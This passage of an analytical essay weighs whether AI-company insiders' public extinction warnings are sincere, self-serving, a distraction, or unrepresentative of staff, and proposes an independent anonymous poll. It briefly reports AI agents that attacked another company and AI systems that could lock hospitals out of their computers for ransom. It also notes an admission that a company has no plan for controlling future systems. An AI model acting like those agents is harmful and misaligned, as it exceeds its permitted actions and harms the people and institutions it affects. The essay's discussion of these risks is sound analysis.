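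Coxon also described a motive for silence that Bensinger had not listed. He told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that state of mind might talk freely about extinction over lunch but never mention it to a reporter, because doing so seems pointless. Better legal protection wouldn't change this, but a realistic plan for slowing down might.

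### Marketing and distraction

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. The investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" aimed at smaller competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, others call the warnings a way to advertise how powerful the products are. The timing helped the critics' case, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and warning that AI might overpower humanity can make the technology sound valuable.

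Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is a good answer about his Anthropic shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he called OpenAI irresponsible, so his warning would have been an odd advertisement for it. The suspicion of marketing fits Hubinger and Thomas better, because they still worked for Anthropic. Thomas wrote that he would gladly destroy his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival, but that claim is hard to test. Hubinger's post is more persuasive because he admitted that the company has no plan for controlling its product's successors, which a marketing department would hardly choose to tell customers, even if it wanted them to hear that the product is dangerously clever.

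The companies may benefit even if all of these people are sincere. LeCun made this point about Hinton in 2023, and it applies equally to Hubinger. Amodei has angrily denied trying to control the industry (Fortune, 2025), and both companies say they sincerely want regulation. Those replies are about motives, but someone would have to examine a rule itself to find out whether it would protect large companies from small ones.

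Sincere people can also be wrong. Newport, a critic of the companies, suspects that many of their leaders and staff have a kind of faith in technological salvation, and that it drives them to build unpredictable agents they don't need for revenue. On that view, their fear is honest but comes from the same faith as their ambition. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking the person who fixes your air conditioning about climate change, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Delangue has a point about Coxon's forecast, because training large models doesn't make anyone an expert on how humanity might end. But Coxon was also reporting what his colleagues believe, which he could know from working with them.

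Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In one version, mentioned in the Hindustan Times article from the Wall Street Journal, companies use the warnings to keep regulators from dealing with other matters, such as the construction of data centres. If that was the aim, it has not worked well, since concern about data centres seems to have grown alongside concern about extinction. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

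The complaint is stronger when it is about researchers' priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues found in 2024 that far more researchers worried about misuse and misinformation than about extinction, yet no resignation over misinformation has had 100 million views. Robinson's essay is harder to dismiss as a distraction because he wrote about agents that had already attacked another company and, as 444 notes, about AI systems that could lock hospitals out of their own computers and demand a ransom.

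### Are the people who speak typical?

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was too broad even by his own account, since he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart. Five of the seven people in the table worked at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with the aim of avoiding an AI catastrophe and attracted employees who shared it. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that many of the people most focused on the danger "happen to work at Anthropic". Even if most people there were worried, we could infer little from that about engineers at Meta or Nvidia.

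The replies to a famous post are also a poor sample of opinion within one company. Non-response bias is probably worse here than in the surveys, because a calm researcher has little reason to post and may not want to argue with colleagues in front of millions of people. The replies also weren't independent, because each person could see that Hubinger had already spoken up.

The July statement has broader support, with more than a thousand signers, including some who lead research at their companies. But the reports don't include how many employees saw it and declined to sign. Someone could also support having the means to slow down while thinking extinction very unlikely.

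Insiders can answer that self-selection works in both directions. People who find the danger unbearable leave, as Coxon did, or never apply, and those who remain have a financial reason to feel reassured. Insiders have also seen systems that their critics have not. These are fair points, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. An anonymous poll of all technical staff at each leading company would help, particularly if it asked for their own estimate of the risk, the figure they would give a journalist, and their guess at their colleagues' average. An independent organisation would have to run it, because employees might not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous.

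The poll would also need to happen soon. If many worried researchers follow Bengio's advice and leave, the remaining staff would be less worried on average in a later poll, even if nobody had changed their mind.
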